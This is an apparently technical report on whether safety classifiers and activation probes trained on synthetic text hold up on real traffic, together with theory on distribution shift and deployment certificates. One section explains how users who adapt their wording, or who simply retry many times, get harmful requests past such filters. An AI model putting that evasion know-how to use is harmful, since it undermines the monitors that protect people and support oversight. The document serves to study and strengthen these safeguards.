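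*PQ learning*, a framework that Ginsberg and colleagues built on, lets the learner decline individual inputs instead of the whole dataset. With high probability, the share of inputs from the training distribution that it declines plus the share of deployment inputs that it accepts and gets wrong must stay below a chosen limit. This must hold for any two input distributions, as long as one labelling rule from a known family applies to both. If the deployment inputs are very different from the training inputs, the learner can meet the limit by declining nearly all of them. Ginsberg and colleagues point out that the original algorithm handles only two classes and assumes noiseless labels and perfect training, and that the number of examples it needs grows with the square of the training set's size. The Detectron, their practical adaptation, raises an alarm instead of guaranteeing a limit on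 errors.

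## Do classifiers trained on synthetic text hold up on real traffic?

Companies that run language models use classifiers to flag conversations that could lead to harm, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Real examples are scarce, so developers often train these classifiers largely on text written by language models. Results from 2025 and 2026 show that such classifiers can have low false-alarm rates on real traffic, but nobody knows how many harmful conversations they miss. Ordinary changes, such as a longer prompt, can also make some classifiers fail almost completely.

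A *text classifier* is a separate language model that takes the conversation as input and outputs a score. A *probe* is a much smaller model that takes activations as input, the internal numbers that the monitored model computes as it processes the conversation. The simplest probe calculates a weighted sum of the activations at each token (a word or part of a word) and averages these sums. A probe adds almost no computation because the monitored model has already computed the activations.

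### A written policy in place of a simulator

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic generates training data for its classifiers. The process starts with a *constitution*, a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits content about high-school chemistry and restricts content about purifying controlled chemicals. A language model that has not been trained to refuse writes queries for every category, then harmful and harmless replies. Translating and paraphrasing the text then makes it more varied. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses a similar process to produce about 1.26 million prompts, of which 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to the boundary of a rule, and 17% are ordinary.

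The constitution, the prompts and the generating model together replace the physical simulator, but their uncertain settings are much harder to list. Unlike an energy scale, the wording of a prompt has no measured uncertainty, and changing it can alter the topic, style and length of the generated text at once. Switching to another model is a two-point variation, with the same weaknesses as switching from Pythia to Herwig.

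The labels are also less certain than in particle physics, where a simulated electron is an electron by construction. A language model asked for a harmless question may write a harmful one. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), a paper from Apple, therefore treats the initial labels as weak and needing cleaning. It also borrows the term "sim-to-real gap" for the difference between synthetic and real text.

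### Tests on text from other sources

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a language model's output could have serious consequences. GPT-4o wrote pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes situations for many topics and kinds of user, then wrote messages to fit them in four languages and various tones, lengths and styles. Removing ambiguous cases left about 8,000 messages. The probes used activations from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model.

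McKenzie and colleagues tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical reports, doctor–patient conversations and social-media posts about mental health. The average AUC was about 0.92, which is good for probes trained on no text from these sources. But at the threshold that flags 1% of low-stakes messages, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones. They conclude that the probe could not work alone where false alarms directly affect users, and suggest using it as a first filter, with a classifier that uses more compute checking the doubtful cases.

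Real traffic would probably be harder. The test sets contained equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes messages, so 98% of the flags at this threshold were correct. If only one message in 100 were high-stakes, that figure would fall to 30%. The researchers also removed ambiguous messages from the test sets. They had used other samples from four of the six datasets while developing the probes, so only two datasets were entirely new. On one of these, the mental-health posts, the probes did worse than almost every language-model classifier in the comparison, and the researchers don't know why.

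GPT-4o labelled both the training messages and the test messages. When the researchers labelled a sample by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of messages and with each other on only 78%. An error rate measured against GPT-4o's labels could therefore differ by up to 13 percentage points from one measured against human labels. People disagree about what counts as high-stakes, so more careful labelling would not settle every case.

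McKenzie and colleagues also trained probes on a single language, tone, length or style and tested them on the others. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. But in hand-written tests, a probe flagged a harmless question about leaving through emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". That word was one of the strongest clues in the synthetic data, where a classifier using only word counts reached 89% accuracy. As with simulated collisions, stable results across the settings that developers varied did not rule out errors caused by other features of the data.

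### From short prompts to long ones

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studies probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data were only partly synthetic. Some of the harmless prompts came from real traffic, security experts selected the short harmful requests, and a language model generated the longer, multi-turn exchanges.

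The researchers tested whether probes trained on short prompts also work on very long ones, keeping each probe's threshold fixed. They made the long prompts by adding whole code repositories to short requests. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Harmful requests missed, short | Harmful requests missed, long | False alarms on ordinary prompts, short | False alarms on ordinary prompts, long |
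|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens only | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average over 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The five probes perform similarly on short prompts but very differently on long ones, because they combine the token scores in different ways. A plain average dilutes the evidence, since a harmful request of 100 tokens makes up only one part in 9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt. Taking the maximum causes more false alarms on longer prompts, because more tokens have a chance to score highly by accident. If each token in a harmless prompt had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt would cause a false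 alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. Averaging over ten tokens before taking the maximum smooths out isolated high scores while still letting a short harmful request stand out.

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Developers can list and vary prompt lengths, so this shift is one of the easier ones to prepare for. Kramár and colleagues chose the ten-token design after comparing test results, so its figures may be slightly optimistic. Their long prompts are also artificial and may differ from real long conversations.

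The false-alarm rate depends on the topic too. The ten-token probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless short prompts about cybersecurity. If these cybersecurity prompts grew from 1% to 10% of harmless short traffic, the overall false-alarm rate would rise from 0.76% to 1.3%, even if the rate for each kind of prompt stayed the same.

### False alarms on live traffic

Anthropic tested its text classifiers for chemical weapons on 5,000 random user conversations from Claude.ai. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and Anthropic reports that the increase was not statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues had set the thresholds using WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and OR-Bench, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals. With the same training method but a different constitution (the written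 policy), the false-alarm rate was about 1.74%, so a low rate under one constitution may not carry over to another.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared test and production rates for several newer systems, with thresholds set so that each classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

| System | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output | 0.073% |
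| One classifier that sees both | 0.038% |
| Small classifier that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 0.036% |

The flag rate on WildChat was 1.4 to 2.8 times the rate in production. For the last system, part of the difference arises because the researchers set the larger classifier's threshold on its own, but the small classifier keeps some conversations from reaching it. Overstating the rate is the more cautious error, but another public dataset might understate it. An average can also hide differences between groups of users. With thresholds that gave the same flag rate on WildChat, a probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

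Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system, which combines a probe with a text classifier, for a month as a shadow deployment, scoring live conversations without blocking any. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, about a third less than the 0.073% they measured for their own version of the earlier design. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the result as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but that system had a different constitution and thresholds.

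A refusal rate limits the false-alarm rate even without labels. Every false alarm is a refusal, so the system wrongly refused at most 0.05% of traffic that month, apart from sampling error. There is no similar limit on missed harmful conversations, because a random sample contains too few of them. Developers therefore estimate the miss rate on prompts that people or models wrote for testing, and the estimate applies to real harmful conversations only if they resemble those prompts.

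### Methods that carry over from other fields

Generating varied text serves the same purpose as domain randomisation in robotics. Sharma and colleagues found that using more kinds of rewording in training generally raised the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from robotics because their harmful test prompts were constructed, like the training data, whereas Tobin and colleagues tested their networks on photographs of real objects.

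Methods that use labelled samples of real traffic apply more directly here. In tests by McKenzie and colleagues, adding 32 labelled messages from a target dataset improved the probes, and the synthetic data still helped when 256 were available. Developers need a separate random sample of traffic to measure the error rate. Prediction-powered inference could reduce the hand labelling this requires, using a language model's labels in place of the simulated outcomes.

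Invariance training, which teaches a classifier to give the same scores whichever model wrote the text, looks less promising. Ghosh and Nachman's warning about event generators would apply, because similar scores on text from two models don't show that the classifier works on text written by people.

The four main studies, by McKenzie, Kramár, Sharma, Cunningham and their colleagues, report stress tests and measurements, but none states an uncertainty set or gives a certificate for deployment. Such measurements could support a narrow certificate. For example, if the classifiers caused refusals in 19 of 5,000 conversations sampled at random from a period's traffic, then with 95% confidence they caused refusals in less than 0.56% of all traffic in that period. This bounds the rate of false alarms but not the rate of misses. A certificate based on distance would be difficult to apply, because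 adding a code repository to a harmful request changes almost all of the text without changing the label.

### Users who adapt to the filter

All the guarantees so far treat the deployment distribution Q as fixed. This is reasonable for particle collisions, which a new tagger doesn't affect, but people change what they write when a filter blocks them. Someone whose harmless question is refused may reword it or go elsewhere, and someone with a harmful aim has a reason to keep trying. Q then depends on the classifier, so an error rate measured before deployment may not hold afterwards, even if the sample was random.

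Suppose the positives in the one-feature example are harmful requests, and their senders learn to word them in a way that lowers each request's feature value by 0.5. Harmless requests stay the same. The classifier then misses 30.9% of harmful requests, up from 15.9%, but its false-alarm rate stays at 15.9%, so developers who monitor only false alarms would not notice the change. Lowering the threshold by 0.5 would restore the old miss rate but raise the false-alarm rate to 30.9%, and the senders could then adapt again.

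Repeated attempts raise a user's chance of getting a harmful message past a classifier, even if the user learns nothing from each refusal. If the classifier misses 5% of harmful messages and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The miss rate per message is therefore lower than the rate at which persistent users succeed.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries typically find new ways around defences that used to work. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the classifier, and they cite work suggesting that doing so may be impossible. An uncertainty set that covered adaptive users would have to include every distribution they could produce in response, including any wording of a harmful request that still serves its purpose. Developers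 can hire testers to look for wordings that the classifier misses, but as with attacks on jet taggers, they may not find the worst case. Developers can also keep labelling fresh samples of traffic and retraining, though each sample reflects how users behaved before the latest change to the classifier.

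## Why can no certificate cover every unmodelled shift?

Every guarantee so far has needed either labelled deployment data or an assumption about how deployment relates to the simulation. More simulated data or unlabelled inputs cannot replace these, because two deployments can share the same simulation and the same unlabelled inputs but have very different correct labels.

### Two worlds with the same data

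Let R be a region of inputs where the simulated labels are no guide to the real ones, either because the simulator never produces such inputs or because it models them wrongly. Let ρ be the share of deployment inputs that fall in R. Now imagine two worlds with the same simulator, the same deployment inputs and the same labels outside R. In world A every input in R is positive, and in world B every input in R is negative. The proof takes three steps:

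1. The simulated data and the unlabelled deployment data have the same distribution in both worlds. A procedure that uses only these data therefore behaves the same way in both.
2. Suppose the procedure returns a classifier f, and let u be the share of deployment inputs that lie in R and that f labels negative. All of these are errors in world A. The remaining share, ρ − u, consists of inputs in R that f labels positive, and all of these are errors in world B.
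3. The two error rates therefore add up to at least ρ, so the larger one is at least ρ/2.

No error limit below ρ/2 can be true in both worlds. Even if the procedure's output depends on random sampling, each limit it outputs below ρ/2 is false in at least one world. If it outputs such limits with probability p, then in one of the worlds it outputs a false limit with probability at least p/2. A procedure with 95% confidence can therefore output a limit below ρ/2 at most 10% of the time.

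To get an error rate of ρ/2 in both worlds, a classifier has to split the inputs in R evenly between the positive and negative labels, for example by tossing a coin. A classifier that labels them all positive has an error rate of at least ρ in world B.

The damage depends on the size of R. If R contains only inputs that are easy to recognise, such as the faulty readings of 1,000, developers can count them and so put an upper limit on the damage. If R also contains inputs that look normal, nothing in the data shows where R is or how large it is. If R could be the whole input space, the lowest provable limit is 50%.

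One labelled case from R is enough to tell world A from world B. Realistically, there are more than two possible worlds, because each part of R could have its own labels. A random sample still measures the total error if it is large enough to include cases from R.

An assumption works by ruling out at least one of the worlds. For example, the total variation distance between worlds A and B is ρ, so at least one of them is at least ρ/2 from the simulation. Developers who assume a radius smaller than ρ/2 exclude that world without evidence from the data.

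### A bound with a term that nobody can measure

Researchers who study *domain adaptation*, which means learning from one distribution in order to classify inputs from another, have worked out which assumptions are enough. The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns a family H of classifiers, such as all thresholds on one number, and uses two quantities:

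- The divergence d compares how often two classifiers disagree in simulation and in deployment. It is twice the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of classifiers in H.
- The joint error λ is the smallest value of err_P(h) + err_Q(h) for any single classifier h in H, where P is the simulation and Q is the deployment distribution.

For every classifier f in H,

err_Q(f) ≤ err_P(f) + d/2 + λ.

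To prove this, let h* be the classifier with the smallest joint error. If f errs on a deployment input, either h* errs on it too or f and h* disagree about it. The error of f in deployment is therefore at most err_Q(h*) plus the rate at which f and h* disagree in deployment. That rate is at most d/2 higher than their disagreement rate in simulation, which is at most err_P(f) + err_P(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

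Developers can estimate d from unlabelled inputs, because disagreement between two classifiers doesn't depend on the true label, but the estimate can be imprecise. With 10,000 inputs from each distribution and 95% confidence, the published allowance for sampling error is 19 percentage points even when H contains only thresholds on one number, and it grows as H becomes more complex.

The joint error λ includes the error of h* in deployment, so it can't be estimated without deployment labels. Suppose the deployment inputs in the one-feature example have the same distribution as the simulated ones, which makes d zero. If the labels also follow the simulation, λ is 31.7%. If every label is flipped, each classifier's error rates in simulation and deployment add up to 100%, so λ is 100%. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases and can't be used to tell which value is correct.

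Even if λ is known, the bound may be too loose to be useful. For an offset of 0.5 in the one-feature example, the three terms are 15.9%, 12.1% and 33.2%, so the bound is 61.2%, while the true error rate is 18.8%. With no shift, the bound is still 47.6%, because λ includes the unavoidable errors twice. The bound is informative only if some classifier is nearly perfect both in simulation and in deployment.

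### Impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no learner can do without either the divergence term or the λ term, even under covariate shift. They considered learners that receive any quantity of labelled training data and unlabelled deployment inputs. Covariate shift with a small divergence does not guarantee success, and neither does covariate shift with a small λ. For each case, they constructed deployments in which any learner has at least a 50% chance of returning a classifier that errs on at least half the inputs.

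One construction places closely spaced points along a line. The training inputs are the odd-numbered points, all labelled negative, and the deployment inputs are the even-numbered points. No threshold can distinguish the two sets well, so the divergence is tiny. The covariate shift assumption holds automatically, since no input occurs in both sets. But the even-numbered points could all be labelled positive or all be labelled negative, so R covers the whole deployment distribution.

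The same paper shows how badly training with importance weighting can go wrong. Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, and each classifier labels everything below some threshold positive. The training inputs are spread evenly over this range, and all are positive except those between 0.85 and 0.95, which are negative. All deployment inputs lie above 0.95. Without weighting, the best threshold is 0.85, so the classifier labels every deployment input negative. With weighting, only the training inputs above 0.95 count, so it labels every deployment input positive. Weighting therefore reduces the error from 100% to zero if the deployment inputs are in fact positive, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are negative, and the learner receives the same data in both cases.

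These are worst cases. Real labels rarely alternate between neighbouring points, and the construction with odd and even points does not apply when developers can assume that similar inputs have the same label. The theorems show that assuming covariate shift alone is not enough, and that some assumption of this kind is also necessary.

Two years later, Ben-David and Urner strengthened the result in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*. They assumed that a small known family contains a perfect classifier for the deployment data. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that the training and deployment input distributions were also similar, and that no kind of deployment input was much rarer in training than in deployment. Even in this favourable setting, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But Ben-David and Urner also found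 settings in which most of these examples can be unlabelled deployment inputs, so unlabelled data provably help when the assumptions are right.

A popular way to reduce the divergence is to train a network whose internal features have the same distribution for simulated and deployment inputs. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample showing that such features and a low training error don't guarantee a low deployment error. The network can, for instance, map simulated positives and deployment negatives to the same features. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) constructs a case in which the training objective is as low as possible but the deployment error is arbitrarily bad.

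The testable learners defined in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) don't have to assume a small divergence, but their guarantee still depends on λ. When a model predicts numbers with no upper limit, *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* proves that developers must also assume something about how large the deployment labels can be.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, apply the two-world argument to prediction sets. They require the set to contain the true label with probability 1 − α for each class separately. Including every label always achieves this, so a rule can remain valid without knowing the shift by returning larger sets. They construct two deployments with the same unlabelled inputs but different correct cutoffs, and show that any rule valid in both must return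 unnecessarily large sets in one.

They also calculate how many deployment labels are needed to solve the problem. With ten classes, α = 10% and 95% confidence, their method needs at least 57 labelled cases of a class before it can leave that class out of any set. The number of labels per class needed to estimate the cutoffs to within a small tolerance grows with the inverse square of the tolerance and with the logarithm of the number of classes. They prove that no method based on a fixed number of labels per class can improve on this rate.

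### Equal test scores and different behaviour

The simulation also does not determine which classifier the developers end up with. Suppose that b in the two-feature example is an exact copy of a in simulation. Any weights on a and b that add up to one then produce the same scores and the same error rate of 15.9%, so no simulated test can distinguish between these classifiers. If b has an offset of 2 in deployment, a classifier that uses only a still errs on 15.9% of inputs, one that weights both equally errs on 26.1%, and one that uses only b errs on 42.1%.

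D'Amour, Heller and colleagues called this problem *underspecification* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), and showed that it was common in the networks of the time. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, that shared a starting point but differed in the final stage of training. They tested all the copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on distorted versions of them, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy and the standard deviation between copies, in percentage points.

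| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs also poorly predicted its accuracy on distorted ones. If the only problem were a mismatch between training and deployment data, all copies should have failed in much the same way.

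D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect in ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' AUC varied more on a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The calibration of two copies was similar on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different on the new one.

The same pattern appears in newer systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model six times with different random seeds. The task was transcription rather than classification, but the problem is the same. On held-out recordings like the training data, the share of words transcribed wrongly differed by 0.04 percentage points between seeds. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from other speakers, it differed by 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on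 the familiar recordings did worst. All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed could affect little more than the order of the training data and which connections were temporarily switched off during training. A larger and more varied training set reduced the differences in how well the model worked for different groups of speakers, but did not remove them.

Choosing the best seed after training is not a reliable solution. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) counted the inputs for which small changes provably could not alter each network's label. Seeds that did well on one test set of handwritten digits also did well on another, but for networks trained on the Mars Frost dataset, the correlation between two test sets was as low as 31.1%. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*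 (2025) uses simulations to show that variation between seeds means more evidence is needed to claim that one model is better than another.

An error rate measured on labelled deployment data describes one particular trained network, so underspecification doesn't invalidate it. But underspecification does mean that the result can't be transferred to a retrained copy, even if the copy scores the same in simulation.

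### A wider uncertainty set or a probability for unknown errors

Developers can respond to the two-world argument by including both worlds in the uncertainty set. The limit stays low enough to be useful if the inputs in R are few and recognisable. Otherwise it soon becomes too high. If developers widen the set only along the simulator's existing settings, or between two generators, it may leave out the real deployment altogether, as the tests with Sherpa showed.

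Developers could also assign a probability to the unknown error. If they believe that the simulator's labels in R are entirely wrong with probability π, the expected extra error is at most πρ. For π = 5% and ρ = 20%, that is one percentage point. But the actual extra error would be either 20 points or zero, not the average. The simulated and unlabelled data are equally probable whether the labels in R are right or wrong, so updating on them with Bayes' theorem leaves π unchanged.

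Experience with earlier deployments could support a value for π. If 20 comparable simulators had all proved accurate enough, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be 14%, provided the new simulator is like a random draw from the same group. Few fields have a record that long, and a simulator for a new kind of detector or user may not belong to the group.

### Abstention and restricted use

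A classifier that abstains on R makes no errors there, but someone else then has to deal with those inputs. The classifier must also be able to recognise them, so abstention works for readings of 1,000 but fails for a normal-looking input that the simulator labels wrongly.

Operators usually want a minimum share of inputs answered as well as a maximum error rate, and simple counting shows when the two conflict. Suppose the classifier must answer at least a share β of inputs, with at most a share α of the answers wrong, and that any answer in R might be wrong. At least (1 − α)β of all inputs must then be answered outside R. This is impossible if

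ρ > 1 − (1 − α)β.

For β = 90% and α = 5%, no certificate is possible once R contains more than 14.5% of deployment inputs.

In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study these two requirements under covariate shift. Their procedure either certifies both or refuses to certify. They prove that if developers know only an upper limit on the density ratio, no procedure works for every such shift, however many samples it receives. Developers therefore need to know the ratio or assume a structure that lets them estimate it.

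Liu and colleagues tested both options in 1,024 synthetic settings. The procedure issued a certificate in 583 settings with the true density ratio, but in only 8 with an estimated ratio. None of these certificates was wrong. They then tested the procedure on a question-answering system, using labelled questions about Wikipedia articles and unlabelled questions about news stories, and it issued no certificate in 2,000 attempts. A later check against the labels suggested that no available threshold would have met both requirements, so withholding certificates was probably justified.

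Developers can restrict where people use the classifier instead of declining individual inputs. A hospital could limit the retinal network to the four camera types in its training data, and a company could limit a probe to prompts below a certain length. D'Amour and colleagues likewise argue for testing medical models in the clinical settings and on the populations where doctors will use them. A restriction makes the product less useful, and somebody has to enforce it. It can also refer only to things people can observe. For example, a rule about camera types doesn't exclude patients with a disease missing from the training data.

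An error rate certified for broad use may not hold for a narrower use. If the certified error rate is 2% across all cameras and one type of camera supplies a tenth of the images, the error rate for that type could be as high as 20%. Developers who restrict the conditions of use therefore have to measure the error again under those conditions.

### Repeated sampling and the expiry of certificates

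Labelled deployment data show which world the developers were in when they collected the sample, but not which world comes next. If nothing changes after the test in world A, but all the labels in R are reversed the following day in world B, then all the data collected up to the test, including the labels, are the same in both worlds. D'Amour and colleagues similarly describe a held-out test as a guarantee about future data from the tested distribution.

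Deployment can change in many ways after a test. Detectors age, hospitals buy new cameras, and chatbot users learn to word their requests differently. A software update can unintentionally change the inputs, and replacing the language model that a probe monitors gives the probe a different kind of input. Developers may also retrain the classifier itself. Tests on unlabelled inputs detect only some of these changes.

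To give a certificate a fixed lifetime, developers have to assume a maximum rate at which the deployment distribution changes. If its total variation distance from the tested distribution grows by at most v per month, a certified error limit of ε becomes ε + vt after t months. With ε = 2% and v = 0.5 percentage points, a certificate for a maximum error rate of 4% lasts four months. Past measurements can suggest a value for v, but they can't rule out a sudden change.

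The alternative is to keep labelling random samples. Ben-David and colleagues show how this reduces the reliance on simulation in training as well. If training gives a weight of w to the error on labelled deployment data and 1 − w to the error on simulated data, this weighted error differs from the true deployment error by at most

(1 − w)(d/2 + λ),

apart from sampling error. The unknown λ matters less as w approaches one, but the classifier then depends on a smaller set of examples.

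Regular sampling detects large changes quickly and small ones slowly. Suppose the error rate is normally 2%, and developers label 100 random cases a week and investigate whenever they find six or more errors. They will have a false alarm about once every 65 weeks. If the error rate jumps to 10%, they have a 94% chance of noticing within a week. If it rises to 3%, the chance is only 8% each week, so they will typically rely for about two months on a certificate that may no longer be true.
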